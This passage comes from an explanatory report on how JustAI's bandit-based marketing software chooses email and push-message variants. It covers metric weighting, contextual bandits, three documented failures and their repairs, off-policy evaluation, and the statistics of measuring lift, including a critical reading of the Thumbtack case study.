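A metric's influence depends on its typical rate as well as its weight, so the weights are easy to misread. JustAI gives typical rates of about 33% for opens and 0.6% for clicks. If a marketer who cares mainly about clicks gives them a weight of 10 and opens a weight of 1, a typical variant gets 10 × 0.006 = 0.06 points from clicks and 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 points from opens. Opens still count more than five times as much. One of JustAI's own templates had this problem and in effect ranked variants by opens, although its stated goal was clicks.

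The ranking depends on the differences between variants, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. Typical rates matter because metrics with high rates usually have larger absolute differences between variants. Suppose variant A has a 34% open rate and a 0.5% click rate, while variant B has 32% and 0.6%. With the weights above, A scores 0.34 + 0.05 = 0.39 and B scores 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38. Software that used these averages would rank A first, although B gets 20% more clicks.

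A weight of 55 on clicks would balance the two metrics and put B ahead, 0.65 to 0.615. But a large weight also multiplies the random noise in a rare metric. When JustAI tried a range of weights, regret was lowest between 5 and 20. A weight of zero ignored useful information, and 100 made the scores too noisy. JustAI describes a cleaner solution that measures how far each variant is from the average in standard deviations (the typical spread between variants) before applying the weights, so that equal weights give equal influence. Customers may want to ask whether their account works this way.

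It should also ask for the weights. JustAI says the template's key metric determines how the bandit divides traffic, but the engineering article describes a weighted mix of metrics. Both could be true if the key metric normally has most of the weight, but the template that ranked by opens shows that the metric on the screen doesn't always determine the split.

Even with well-chosen weights, a quick signal can favour the wrong message. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) examines a push-notification campaign at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, in which the software learned from a same-day signal. People who gave the signal were more likely to convert later, but the messages that produced the most signals tended to have the fewest conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. A teasing notification could do this by attracting many curious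 people who soon leave. The comparison covered only about five messages, so it is suggestive at best, though a later campaign with five messages showed a similar reversal. The language-learning app could check for the same problem by comparing how its variants rank by clicks and by finished lessons.

### Choosing by the kind of recipient

The method described so far looks for one best variant for everybody. JustAI can also run a separate bandit for each segment, such as free and paid users, which works well when there are only a few large segments. But ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 possible segments, and most would never have enough data.

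A contextual bandit avoids this by learning how each attribute affects the result. Agrawal and Goyal credit the name to a 2007 paper by John Langford and Tong Zhang. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea on more than 33 million records from Yahoo's front page. Software that used readers' characteristics to choose stories got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored them. Readers probably differ more in which news stories they prefer than in which wording of an email they prefer, so a marketer shouldn't expect the same gain.

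JustAI uses disjoint linear Thompson sampling. "Disjoint" means that each variant has its own model and shares no parameters with the others. "Linear" means that the model adds up a separate effect for each of the recipient's attributes. JustAI writes the model as reward ≈ θᵀx + noise, where x is a list of numbers describing the recipient and θ is that variant's list of effects.

Suppose the app's signup form asks whether people are beginners, and half of them are. One variant promises a five-minute first lesson. The other offers a placement test to skip the basics. Their true conversion rates are:

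| Variant | Beginners | Experienced learners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute lesson | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Placement test | 7% | 12% | 9.5% |

An ordinary bandit would settle on the placement test, which converts 950 out of every 10,000 people. A contextual bandit would learn to send each group its better variant and convert 1,100. To do so, it sets x to 0 for a beginner and 1 for an experienced learner and fits a line for each variant:

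- Five-minute lesson: 10% − 4% × x
- Placement test: 7% + 5% × x

These numbers are unknown at the start, so the software keeps a distribution over them, as it did for the rates. For each person, it draws a set of effects for each variant, calculates the predicted result and sends the variant with the highest prediction. If the predictions for Ana, a beginner, are 9.4% for the five-minute lesson and 8.1% for the placement test, she gets the five-minute lesson. Early on, the distributions are wide, so a beginner will sometimes get the placement test, but this becomes rarer as results come in. JustAI's priors (normal-inverse-gamma distributions) cover both the effects and the amount of random noise in the results, since the software has to estimate both.

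With ten attributes of three values each, a linear model needs only 21 numbers per variant, one for the baseline and two for the effects of each attribute. But it can miss combinations. If the placement test appealed only to experienced learners who open their email in the evening, the model would need a separate input for that combination, because adding an effect for "experienced" to an effect for "evening" would not describe it properly. JustAI also compresses the attributes by feature hashing, which assigns each one to a slot in a list of fixed length. The model can't distinguish two attributes that share a slot, though a long list makes this rare.

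Agrawal and Goyal proved that, for a closely related method, total regret grows no faster than about d^(3/2) × √T when the true relationship is linear. Here d is the number of inputs and T is the number of sends, and the formula leaves out slower-growing factors. A hundred times as many sends would raise this limit only about tenfold, so the limit on average loss per send keeps shrinking. Doubling the number of inputs nearly triples the limit, so a customer has reason to include only attributes that might plausibly change which message works.

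JustAI recommends weighted Thompson sampling for well-defined audiences and the contextual method for audiences with many attributes or widely varying preferences, such as a mix of small businesses and large enterprises. But the 2026 engineering article describes linear Thompson sampling, a contextual method, as where its work on thin segments "points next", so the documentation may cover a feature that few campaigns use. A buyer paying for individual personalisation should ask which method its campaigns will use, because a bandit for each segment gives everyone in that segment the same odds of getting each variant.

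A contextual bandit can beat random messages even when personalisation adds nothing. Lee and colleagues simulated recipients who had no individual preferences, and the bandit did 11.6% better than random choice only because it found the messages that were better for everyone. A test of personalisation should therefore compare the bandit with the best single message. When the team ran a live test with five push messages, it found no overall business gain. The five messages performed about equally well in the segment that produced most of the conversions, so any algorithm had little to gain by choosing among them there. In one segment where the messages differed in performance, the software matched them to people better than chance, although the team treated that result as exploratory.

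### The relation to reinforcement learning

JustAI calls both of its methods reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by acting and observing the rewards. The label is defensible because bandits are the simplest case of reinforcement learning. Like full reinforcement learning systems, they learn from their own decisions and have to balance exploration against exploitation. The consulting firm BCG describes the contextual bandit as the most practical form of reinforcement learning for choosing marketing actions.

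A bandit treats each choice separately, without planning for how it will affect later ones. Full reinforcement learning accounts for those effects and tries to maximise the total reward over a series of actions. JustAI gives the example of a five-email onboarding series, in which the software optimises each email independently while tracking conversions for the series as a whole.

The difference matters when an early message affects how people respond to a later one. For example, the app's first email might either offer a discount on the paid plan or encourage people to finish a lesson, and a later email might ask everyone who hasn't subscribed to do so. Out of 1,000 people, the discount email gets 30 to subscribe at once, and about 10 more subscribe after the later email. The lesson email gets only 10 to subscribe at once, but it helps people form a habit, and about 50 more subscribe after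 the later email. Over the series, the lesson email leads to about 60 subscriptions and the discount email to about 40. A bandit that credits the first email only with immediate subscriptions would still choose the discount.

A longer measurement window would help here, because it would credit the first email with later subscriptions. A contextual bandit can also use past behaviour as an input, such as whether Ana has finished a lesson. But it would still choose the message that looks best now, even if another would make the next email more likely to work.

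Planning a sequence of emails takes much more data than choosing each email separately. Five emails with four variants each make 20 variants to assess separately, but 1,024 possible sequences. Reinforcement learning systems don't have to try every sequence, but they still need more exploration than a bandit does. BCG recommends a contextual bandit with a well-chosen short-term reward for most companies. JustAI's Sequence Optimizer does part of this planning, but it could still be a bandit, because three emails have only six possible orders and the software could treat each order as a variant.

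Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rates and acts as if they were true. It doesn't plan ahead, even for a single email, by working out how much a test now would help later. Qu and colleagues calculated a policy that does look ahead in a simple problem with two options, and its regret was substantially lower than Thompson sampling's. Thompson sampling is still popular because it is simple and usually performs well.

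Some of JustAI's competitors present their products as planning systems. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) says that Aampe, which also sells agents for marketing messages, models each person's changing situation and chooses the content, timing and channel to maximise total reward over time. But Aampe also uses Thompson sampling to balance exploration and exploitation, so the label "planning system" alone is a poor guide to how two products differ. A buyer could ask each vendor whether its software would ever send a message with a lower expected immediate return to improve the results of later ones.

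## Finding and correcting poor choices by the software

In its engineering article, JustAI describes three ways its bandits failed on customers' campaigns. The company blames the settings rather than the algorithm, because its shared defaults have to suit campaigns with very different amounts of data.

| Failure | Repair | Reported gain in conversions | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre variant held about 82% of sends for six months | Treat all estimates as less certain and correct for good and bad days | 12.6% | Live comparison with a random holdout |
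| 21,394 segments had too little data each | Share data across segments | About 18% | Replay |
| Up to a quarter of sends stayed random indefinitely | Reduce the random share as data accumulates | 3.5% on one campaign, 10% on another | Replay |

A replay runs a campaign's past traffic through a copy of the software with new settings and estimates how many conversions those settings would have produced. JustAI says all three repairs are now in use, but it has published a result from a live randomised test only for the first.

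### One message with 82% of the sends

The first failure affected an onboarding email. Almost nobody received the better variants, because a prior worth 1,000 sends outweighed their early successes and the leading variant had so much data that it won nearly every draw.

Suppose the median rate is 2% and the leader has converted 4% of 50,000 recipients. A new variant gets 2 conversions in its first 40 sends, a raw rate of 5%. Its estimated rate is (20 + 2) ÷ (1,000 + 40), or 2.1%, about four standard deviations below the leader's.

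JustAI's repair, which it calls ESS widening (ESS stands for effective sample size), divides both parameters of each Beta distribution by the same number. The averages stay the same, but the distributions get wider. Dividing by ten has this effect:

| | New variant | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, before and after | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Beta parameters before | 22 and 1,018 | 2,020 and 48,980 |
| Beta parameters after | 2.2 and 101.8 | 202 and 4,898 |
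| Standard deviation before | 0.45 points | 0.09 points |
| Standard deviation after | 1.4 points | 0.27 points |
| Share of draws won before | under 0.05% | over 99.95% |
| Share of draws won after | about 10% | about 90% |

At 1,000 sends a day, the new variant would go from about one email every three days to about 100 a day. Random exploration alone would be much slower. If 5% of sends were random and ten variants shared them equally, each would get five a day and take more than six months to reach 1,000 sends.

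Widening only gives the new variant a trial. If its true rate is 6%, its share should rise to nearly half after another 1,000 sends. If its true rate is 2%, its share should fall to about 5%, and the trial will have lost about 20 conversions. JustAI acknowledges that widening can't help when the leader is the best variant.

Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* described this operation in 2011, before JustAI named it, as a form of "posterior reshaping". In their simulations, narrowing the distributions often reduced regret, but a few runs then went very badly. Widening them therefore probably makes most campaigns perform slightly worse but rescues the occasional one that gets stuck. A company with thousands of bandits should expect some to get stuck.

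Discounting, a related repair, reduces the weight of old results at every update. The version in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) also widens the distributions of variants that aren't being sent while keeping their averages almost constant. Such repairs can reduce performance when nothing has changed. In Kim's simulations of that case, discounting roughly doubled regret, and the best variant ended with about 93% of traffic instead of 99%.

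In *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, Gulati, Wang and Au (2026) compared software that could discount only after statistical evidence of a change with software that could discount at any time. Waiting for evidence cut regret by 28% in one large set of simulations but raised it by 8% in another. No single rule suits every campaign, which is a reason for JustAI to widen the distributions only where it finds signs of trouble.

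### Correcting for good and bad days

JustAI paired widening with a second change, because a variant can look good just by going out on good days. Suppose variant B converts 10% more people than variant A on every day, but A gets most of the sends on a day when everybody buys more:

| | Ordinary day | Good day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 320 of 8,000 (4.0%) | 3.60% |
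| Variant B | 176 of 8,000 (2.2%) | 88 of 2,000 (4.4%) | 2.64% |

A appears far better overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. JustAI's correction, pool normalisation, rescales each day's conversions so that the variants together convert at the same median rate every day. In this example, the corrected rates are 3.02% for A and 3.22% for B. B is ahead again, but by only 6%, because each day's overall rate depends partly on which variant got most of the traffic. JustAI applies the correction only on days when the variants together meet a threshold of 20 conversions.

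Amazon has seen a similar failure in live marketing tests. In *Best of Three Worlds*, Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024) gave half the traffic to Thompson sampling and half to a method that splits traffic evenly among variants and drops clear losers. In one test, the even-split method dropped a variant as the worst after two weeks, while Thompson sampling ended up giving that variant nearly 100% of its traffic. All the variants had improved just as Thompson sampling was moving traffic to that one, so its average rose while the others' averages stayed at their old levels. The team chose striking examples from dozens of tests, so the paper doesn't show how common such failures are.

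Even splits can also beat adaptive methods. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) simulated 241 changing environments based on 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. Adaptive methods often did worse than an even split because they overreacted to temporary early results. Those simulations had only ten updates of 100 observations each, far less data than a large email campaign provides.

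In Kim's simulations, discounting didn't help when the overall conversion rate fluctuated at every update. Widening might not have solved that problem either, so the daily correction may account for much of the effect of JustAI's repair. JustAI made both changes together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

On the day JustAI turned them on, the old leader's share fell from 82% to about 5%, and a variant that had received little traffic emerged as the best. JustAI's results table describes the 12.6% as a comparison between this winner and the control, which was the original email, so it doesn't measure the repair's gain over the old allocation. If the old leader was already 5% better than the original, for example, replacing it with the winner would have added only about 7%.

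The reported z-score of 4.3 means that the gain was 4.3 times its standard error, which gives a 95% range of roughly 7% to 18%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The figure could still be somewhat too high if JustAI picked the winner from the same data, because the top variant has usually had some luck. It also isn't directly comparable with the lift on customers' dashboards, since JustAI's *Reading Results* defines lift as the performance of all its variants combined against the control.

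### Segments with too little data

The second failure was on a campaign with 30 variants and a separate bandit for each of 21,394 segments. In the replay, the repair added 5,161 conversions a day, or about 18%, which implies nearly 29,000 a day before the repair. That is plenty for one bandit, but each segment's bandit averaged little more than one conversion a day, with up to 30 variants to compare.

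As a result, the software allocated messages almost at random. JustAI reports that the leading variant's 7.3% share was close to an even split. An even split among all 30 variants would give each one 3.3%, so presumably many segments could receive only some of them.

JustAI's repair is partial pooling, in which a segment with little data borrows from the campaign as a whole. In its usual form, the estimate for a variant in one segment is:

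estimate = (n × r + τ × m) ÷ (n + τ)

Here r is the variant's rate in that segment after n sends, m is its rate across the whole campaign, and τ sets how much weight the campaign-wide rate gets. Suppose m is 3% and τ is 500. A segment with 2 conversions in 20 sends has a raw rate of 10%, but its estimate is only 3.3%. A segment with 250 conversions in 5,000 sends has a raw rate of 5% and an estimate of 4.8%, because it has enough data of its own to outweigh the campaign-wide rate.

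The old prior gave every variant in an empty segment the same starting rate, so the software had no basis for choosing among them. Pooling bases each variant's starting rate on its results in other segments. JustAI found that simply weakening the old prior made results worse on one campaign with little data, presumably because noise then had more influence.

*Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023) proves, for a simplified model, that pooled estimates become precise faster than separate ones, and supports this with simulations and real experiments. An advertising system described in *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) pools data at several levels, so a group without data gets the rate of the next larger group instead of going straight to the overall average. For the language-learning app, the estimate for free-plan beginners in Spain could draw first on data from free-plan beginners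 everywhere, then on data from all users.

Pooling makes the software slower to detect exceptions. If a variant converts 3% of recipients overall but none in one segment, its estimated conversion rate there would still be 2.1% after 200 sends.

The 18% also doesn't show that personalisation worked, because the comparison was with a nearly random allocation, not a single bandit for the whole audience. A live test should have been easy, since a tenth of this campaign's traffic would produce nearly 2,900 conversions a day.

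### Random sends that never declined

JustAI's third failure came from epsilon, the share of traffic assigned to variants at random. Epsilon stayed fixed, so random assignment lost the same number of conversions every month, long after the best variant was clear.

The repair starts epsilon at a high rate, ε₀, and lowers it towards a small minimum, ε_min, as the number of observations n grows. An exponential decline fits JustAI's description:

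ε = ε_min + (ε₀ − ε_min) × e^(−n/κ)

The constant κ sets how quickly epsilon falls. If the language-learning app optimises 216,000 sends a year with epsilon fixed at 25%, 54,000 of them are random. If epsilon instead falls from 25% to 2% with κ = 20,000, only about 8,900 are. With one variant that converts 9.2% and three that convert 8.0%, a random send is on average 0.9 percentage points less likely to convert than a send of the best variant. Letting epsilon fall would therefore add about 400 conversions a year, about 2% of the total of nearly 20,000.

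JustAI's replayed gains of 3.5% and 10% require larger differences between variants. If a quarter of sends were random and the rest went to the best variant, ending the random sends would raise conversions by 3.5% only if the average variant converted about 14% less than the best. That gap is quite plausible, but a 10% gain would require a gap of about 36%, which means some variants would have to be very weak.

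Reducing exploration also makes changes harder to detect. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that forced exploration is needed to detect changes reliably, because a bandit may otherwise never detect that a variant it seldom sends has improved. For the app, a 2% random share split among four variants gives each weak variant about 90 random sends a month, compared with 1,125 at a 25% random share. If a weak variant's true conversion rate rose from 8% to 12%, those 90 sends would produce about four extra conversions, too few to distinguish from luck.

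Gerogiannis and colleagues propose a method that keeps trying every option on a schedule, tests for changes in the results, and restarts learning when it finds one. It beat the existing methods in their tests, including some on real click data, although a method that gradually reduces the weight of old data did better in some simulations with rapid drift. JustAI's schedule depends on how many observations have accumulated, so it would be sensible for JustAI to raise epsilon again after a redesign, a price change or a new season, and for customers to tell the company about such events.

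### Conversions too rare to guide the choice

Better settings can't make up for a lack of conversions. A standard test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a 20% lift, it needs about this many conversions per variant:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

The number of conversions each variant needs hardly depends on the conversion rate, but when conversions are rarer, it takes more sends to reach that number. At one conversion a day, each variant would need more than a year. JustAI's slightly more cautious figure is 450 days, which rises to 7,000 days (19 years) for a variant with 0.06 conversions a day.

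If the app measured finished lessons, a variant with 4,500 sends a month and an 8% completion rate would get 360 conversions a month, so a test of about five weeks would be enough. If it measured purchases of the paid plan instead, and only 0.5% of recipients bought it, the same test would take nearly a year and a half. A 50% lift would show up after only 60 to 80 conversions, so a test of a rare outcome can still detect an unusually good or bad message.

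When conversions are rare, JustAI chooses messages by a more common signal, such as clicks, and uses conversions only for reporting. It first checks whether variants with more clicks also tend to have more conversions. It treats a correlation of 0.3 or more as safe and one of −0.1 or less as a warning that the signal favours the wrong variants.

The 0.3 threshold is lenient. With ten variants and no real relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in five. When conversions are too rare to rank the variants, the conversion rates used in the correlation are also unreliable. JustAI learned to be careful with such adjustments when it reduced the weight of a metric it considered too sparse and the best variant's share fell from 24% to 10%. The team reversed the change.

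The time window also matters. A same-day signal had ranked messages at Thumbtack almost backwards, and Lee and colleagues found that a longer window reversed the direction of the ranking.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) proposes a compromise for results that take weeks to arrive. Its software predicts the final outcome from early signals and updates the prediction as more information comes in. This could help the app with subscriptions bought a month after signing up, but it would need enough past subscriptions to learn which early signals predict them.

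Moderate delays are a smaller problem than rarity. Chapelle and Li simulated a million choices made by Thompson sampling. Regret barely changed when results arrived every 32 choices instead of after each one, but rose about sixfold when they arrived every 1,000.

### How JustAI looks for the next failure

JustAI has built a monitoring procedure with four steps: detect a problem, estimate the effect of a change, confirm it and apply it.

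**Detecting a problem.** The software measures how evenly a campaign's sends are spread, using a score called normalised entropy. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if one variant gets every send. If one of ten variants had 82% of sends and the others 2% each, the score would be about 0.38. The onboarding campaign's score rose from 0.36 to 0.78 after the repair.

A bandit that has found the best variant should send most traffic to it, so a low score alone isn't a fault. JustAI raises an alarm only if the leading variant also appears to be the wrong one and the problem persists across at least three time windows. It judges the leader on results old enough for late conversions to have arrived. Another alarm detects traffic that swings back and forth between variants. On one campaign, 45 of 49 apparent swings disappeared after JustAI excluded comparisons between days with different sets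 of variants.

The first alarm can miss a wrong leader when the other variants have too little data to show that one of them is better. In the earlier example, the new variant's estimate was 2.1% and the leader's was 4%, so the leader would look like the right choice even if the new variant's true rate were 6%. Reducing random exploration makes such misses more likely. A customer can look for this problem on the dashboard by checking for a dominant variant whose competitors have each had only a few hundred sends.

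**Estimating the effect from past logs.** JustAI then estimates how different settings would have performed. Suppose the software sent variant A with 80% probability and B with 20%, and the team wants to know what an even split would have done:

| | Sends | Conversions | Weight per send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 800 | 16 | 50% ÷ 80% = 0.625 |
| Variant B | 200 | 6 | 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5 |

Inverse-propensity scoring multiplies each conversion by its weight, the new probability of sending that variant divided by the old one. The estimate for the even split is (16 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000, or 2.5%, compared with an actual rate of 2.2%. One more conversion from B would have raised the estimate to 2.75%, so chance can shift the result noticeably when a variant has few sends. A self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sends, which makes the estimate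 steadier but slightly biased.

JustAI relies mainly on a doubly robust estimate, which starts with a model's predictions and uses the logs to correct them. Suppose the model predicts conversion rates of 2% for A and 2.5% for B, which average 2.25% for an even split. A's 16 conversions match the prediction, but B has 6 instead of the predicted 5. The extra conversion adds 1 × 2.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.25 percentage points, so the estimate is again 2.5%. The estimate is unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right.

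An estimate based only on a model's predictions can look precise and still be wrong. On real click data from the retailer ZOZOTOWN, Lee and colleagues found that such an estimate had a very narrow confidence interval that missed the true value, while inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimates had wider intervals that included it.

JustAI also calculates the effective sample size of the weighted data, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 sends above, it is 640. If B had gone to only 10 of the 1,000 people and the new settings would send it to everyone, it would be 10. JustAI accepts an estimate from logs only if the effective sample size is large enough, the doubly robust interval excludes zero and the self-normalised estimate agrees. For larger changes, it uses a replay.

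Testing whole configurations is important because settings interact. On one campaign, correcting the metric used for ranking lowered estimated conversions by 1.5% because a quarter of traffic was still random. Making the same correction and also lowering epsilon, the share of random traffic, raised estimated conversions by 2.7% to 4.2%.

Chapelle and Li note that weighting past decisions works for a fixed way of choosing but not for a bandit that keeps adapting to its own results. Weighting could therefore miss a change that looks good this week and causes another lock after six months. A replay can follow the software over time, but it has little data on variants that were rarely sent. As evidence that its simulator is accurate, JustAI cites an estimated traffic share of 33.9% against a real share of 33.4%. This match doesn't show that the simulator predicts conversions equally well.

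JustAI calls a random holdout of about 10% the way to establish cause and effect. But the holdout described in its help pages always gets the original message, so it can show only whether optimisation beats that message and can't isolate the effect of new settings. To measure that effect, JustAI would need to run the old and new settings side by side on randomly chosen groups, as Fiez and colleagues did at Amazon, and let each version learn only from its own group's results.

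A person at JustAI makes the final change. Customers should ask JustAI to tell them when this happens and to record the old and new settings. Otherwise, they could mistake a sudden shift in traffic for a change in what recipients want.

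## Measuring lift and reading the published customer results

The language-learning app's team can see on the dashboard which variant the software selects most often, but its managers will want to know how many more people finished a lesson because of JustAI. The team needs one random split to choose a variant and a separate one to measure its effect, because a bandit's own data can badly misstate the size of an improvement.

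Suppose two new subject lines each have a true click rate of 2%. After 1,000 sends each, A has 26 clicks and B has 14, purely by chance. The bandit then sends A to 8,000 more people and B to 200, and 2% of each group clicks. A ends with 186 clicks from 9,000 sends (2.07%) and B with 18 from 1,200 (1.50%), so A appears to be 38% better. A's rate has moved close to 2% with the extra sends, but B's remains too low because it got too few to make up for its unlucky start.

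Other vendors have the same problem. Optimizely, which sells a testing tool with its own bandit, warns in *Maximize lift with multi-armed bandit optimizations* that its lift figure has no measure of statistical significance and doesn't guarantee similar results in the future.

### Keeping a fair comparison

The control group provides the separate split. A random group of recipients gets the original email, and the bandit chooses variants only for the rest. JustAI's dashboard compares the control group with all the variants combined, and JustAI advises customers to check this comparison first. The advice is sound because the combined figure avoids the bias of selecting a variant for its good results. It may still understate what the best variant would achieve alone, since it includes results from weaker ones.

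A customer can still bias the comparison by choosing which variants or dates to include. The dashboard can show "All Tested Variants" or "Active Variants Only", which JustAI describes as the variants currently running. The second view leaves out variants the team has archived, usually because they did badly. If the team tests ten variants that are no better than the original and archives the five with the worst luck, the other five will seem to beat the control group. The date filter is useful for separating one test from the next, but trying several date ranges and reporting the best one also exaggerates the lift.

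For a series of emails, the team should also assign people with the persistent method, because the random method can put the same person in both groups.

When the team makes a winner the control for the next test, nobody gets the original email any more. After five rounds with a reported lift of 10% each, a marketer might compound them and claim a total gain of 61%. If the true gain was 3% each time, the total would be only 16%, and the company would have no group still getting the original email to compare against. If the team ends the test instead, JustAI stops tracking live results, so a message that worked because it was new could lose its advantage without anyone noticing.

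Goetz-Weiss and Cai, in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, describe a better design for Datadog, which sells experimentation software. It divides users at random into three groups:

- **The holdout**, typically 1% to 5% of users, keeps the old version throughout.
- **The winners-only group**, also 1% to 5%, takes no part in the tests and gets each winning version after the team has chosen it.
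- **The remainder**, 90% to 98%, takes part in the tests.

Comparing the first two groups gives the combined effect of all the winners. The comparison is fair because neither group's results influenced which versions won. Such a holdout often runs for three months or more, and the team has to set it up before the tests begin.

JustAI announced a similar plan after its work with Thumbtack, the marketplace for local services. One percent of users would get the original messages, another 1% would get JustAI's, and the bandit would choose messages for the other 98%. A buyer should ask whether this feature is available and how large the two groups can be. For the language-learning app, 1% is only 200 signups a month, which would produce about 16 finished lessons.

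The customer should also keep its own records. JustAI warns that customers who use its shipping feature can't reconcile the results on their sending platform and must rely on JustAI's tracking. The app's team could store each user's group and finished lessons in its own database and calculate the lift itself.

### What 1,000 sends can show

By default, JustAI puts 10% of recipients in the control group and considers a variant a winner if it has at least 1,000 sends and a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two messages worked equally well.

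The minimum prevents the software from declaring a winner after a handful of clicks, but it is far too low to detect most improvements. Dividing the earlier formula for conversions by the rate gives the approximate number of sends that each of two equal groups needs:

sends per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (rate × lift²)

| Lift to detect | Sends per group at a 2% click rate | Sends per group at a 0.5% purchase rate |
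|---|---|---|
| 90% | 970 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 78,000 |
| 10% | 78,000 | 314,000 |
| 5% | 314,000 | 1.25 million |

With 1,000 sends per group and a 2% click rate, a test can reliably detect only lifts of about 90% or more. The formula is rough for differences this large, and a more exact calculation shows that the click rate would have to double. For a 10% lift, the exact calculation gives about 81,000 sends per group, close to the figure in the table.

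JustAI's FAQs also recommend 10,000 sends for a whole test. Split evenly between a control group and one new variant, that would be enough to detect a lift of about 40% in a 2% click rate. Dividing the sends among more variants makes each comparison weaker.

A small control group also limits what a test can detect, however many people get the new messages. In one month, the app has 2,000 people in its 10% control group and 18,000 in the other group. At a lesson rate of 8%, the smallest lift the test could reliably detect is about 22%. With 10,000 people in each group, it would be about 13%. An equal split therefore shows sooner whether the new messages beat the old one, while the 10% setting, which JustAI says maximises learning speed, is faster for finding the best variant. A team that mainly wants to know whether JustAI works could start with a 50% control group and reduce it in a later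 test.

### How false winners arise

At a p-value threshold of 0.05, one in twenty comparisons gives a false alarm when the variant has no effect. Half of these false alarms favour the variant, so it has a 2.5% chance of appearing to win.

The risk of a false winner grows with the number of variants. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one useless variant appears to win is about 14% with six variants and about 40% with twenty. JustAI advertises 100 variants a month. A customer that tested that many useless variants should expect two or three false winners, and the dashboard would highlight them in green, its colour for results statistically better than the control.

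Repeated checks add to the problem. The 0.05 threshold is meant for a single look at the results, at a sample size fixed in advance, but JustAI says its experiments run continuously until the customer ships a winner. If a team checks a simple A/B test ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. With six useless variants and ten checks, the test would produce at least one false winner nearly half the time. JustAI guards against this when monitoring its bandits by requiring a problem to persist across three time windows. For winning variants, the help pages describe only the p-value and the minimum number of sends.

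Even when a winning variant is truly better, its measured lift is usually larger than its true lift, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If the original gets 20 clicks from 1,000 sends, a variant with 1,000 sends needs 35 clicks to pass the threshold, a lift of 75%. A variant with a true lift of 10% would need a great deal of luck to win at that stage, and the dashboard would then show a lift of at least 75%. Goetz-Weiss and Cai give a milder example, in which a change with a true effect of 5% has to show 6% to count as significant, so every significant result overstates the effect.

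The error carries over into JustAI's "projected results" feature because it estimates the total effect of giving everybody the winning treatment. A finance team should run a new test before putting that number into a budget.

The app's team can reduce these risks by choosing the metric and the end date before the test starts. With six variants, it could also lower the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.008, which JustAI lets customers do for each template. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm near 5% but requires about 50% more conversions. The simplest safeguard is to test the winner against the original again with new recipients. A variant that won by luck will probably lose its advantage, and the second test will give a fairer estimate of the lift from a variant that is actually better.

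### The Thumbtack campaigns

JustAI's most informative case study is about Thumbtack, where customers request quotes from tradespeople and other professionals. JustAI tested 102 variants across 18 email and push campaigns totaling 3.09 million messages. It used a 50-50 holdout, a much stronger design than the 10% default, and also published the disappointing results.

The work began with push notifications. In the first month, the best click rates rose by up to 80% and open rates by up to 35%. Thumbtack then asked whether the extra clicks led to more requests and revenue, and often they didn't. JustAI writes that some variants with excellent click rates "fizzled post-click" and that requests usually didn't correlate with early signals such as clicks. Some campaigns went out on a single day, which left the bandit algorithm no time to learn which message produced requests. JustAI had also rewarded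 its team for running as many tests as possible, which meant that many recipients got weak variants.

JustAI responded by having the bandit optimise for requests and sessions (visits to the site or app) instead of clicks. It also looked for the characteristics that affected which message worked. How recently someone had used Thumbtack mattered more than home ownership or customer stage. Homeowners tended to respond to prompts about projects, while people in apartments preferred open-ended ones about their "spaces".

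The later results were much smaller. The request rate rose by 1.4% for reminders sent after a project and by 3.75% for customers who had stopped using Thumbtack. JustAI doesn't report whether either figure was statistically significant. An average campaign in this programme had about 172,000 messages. Even with that many in each group, a test could reliably detect a 1.4% lift only if about a third of the messages led to a request, which seems very unlikely for a push notification. Unless the reminder campaign was far larger than average, its 1.4% lift could easily be due to chance. With groups of the same size, a 3.75% lift would be detectable at a request rate of about 6%.

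Across all the campaigns, JustAI's messages did not produce a significant gain in requests per user within a month, although the figure was "trending up". JustAI attributes this mostly to weaker results during early exploration and to a difference in how the two companies counted. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that the messages had little or no effect on requests.

Requests per user is a better measure than requests per message, which can show a lift where none exists. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each make 100 requests. If one group received 20,000 messages and the other 19,000, the rates per message are 0.50% and 0.53%. The second group appears to be 5% ahead, though its members made no more requests. Counting by message also treats five notifications to the same person as five independent trials, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

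JustAI also reports a "requests win rate" of 33.33%, calculated over messages sent. It counts a test as won if requests rose significantly either overall or for at least one variant. The average campaign had 5.7 variants, so including the overall comparison, it had nearly seven chances to win. If the variants had no effect, about 16% of tests would still count as wins at a 2.5% false-positive risk per comparison. A test that looks only for improvements would have a 5% risk per comparison, which would raise the share to 29%. These figures assume that the comparisons were independent and that JustAI didn't correct for making several of them. Checking the results repeatedly would raise the figures further.

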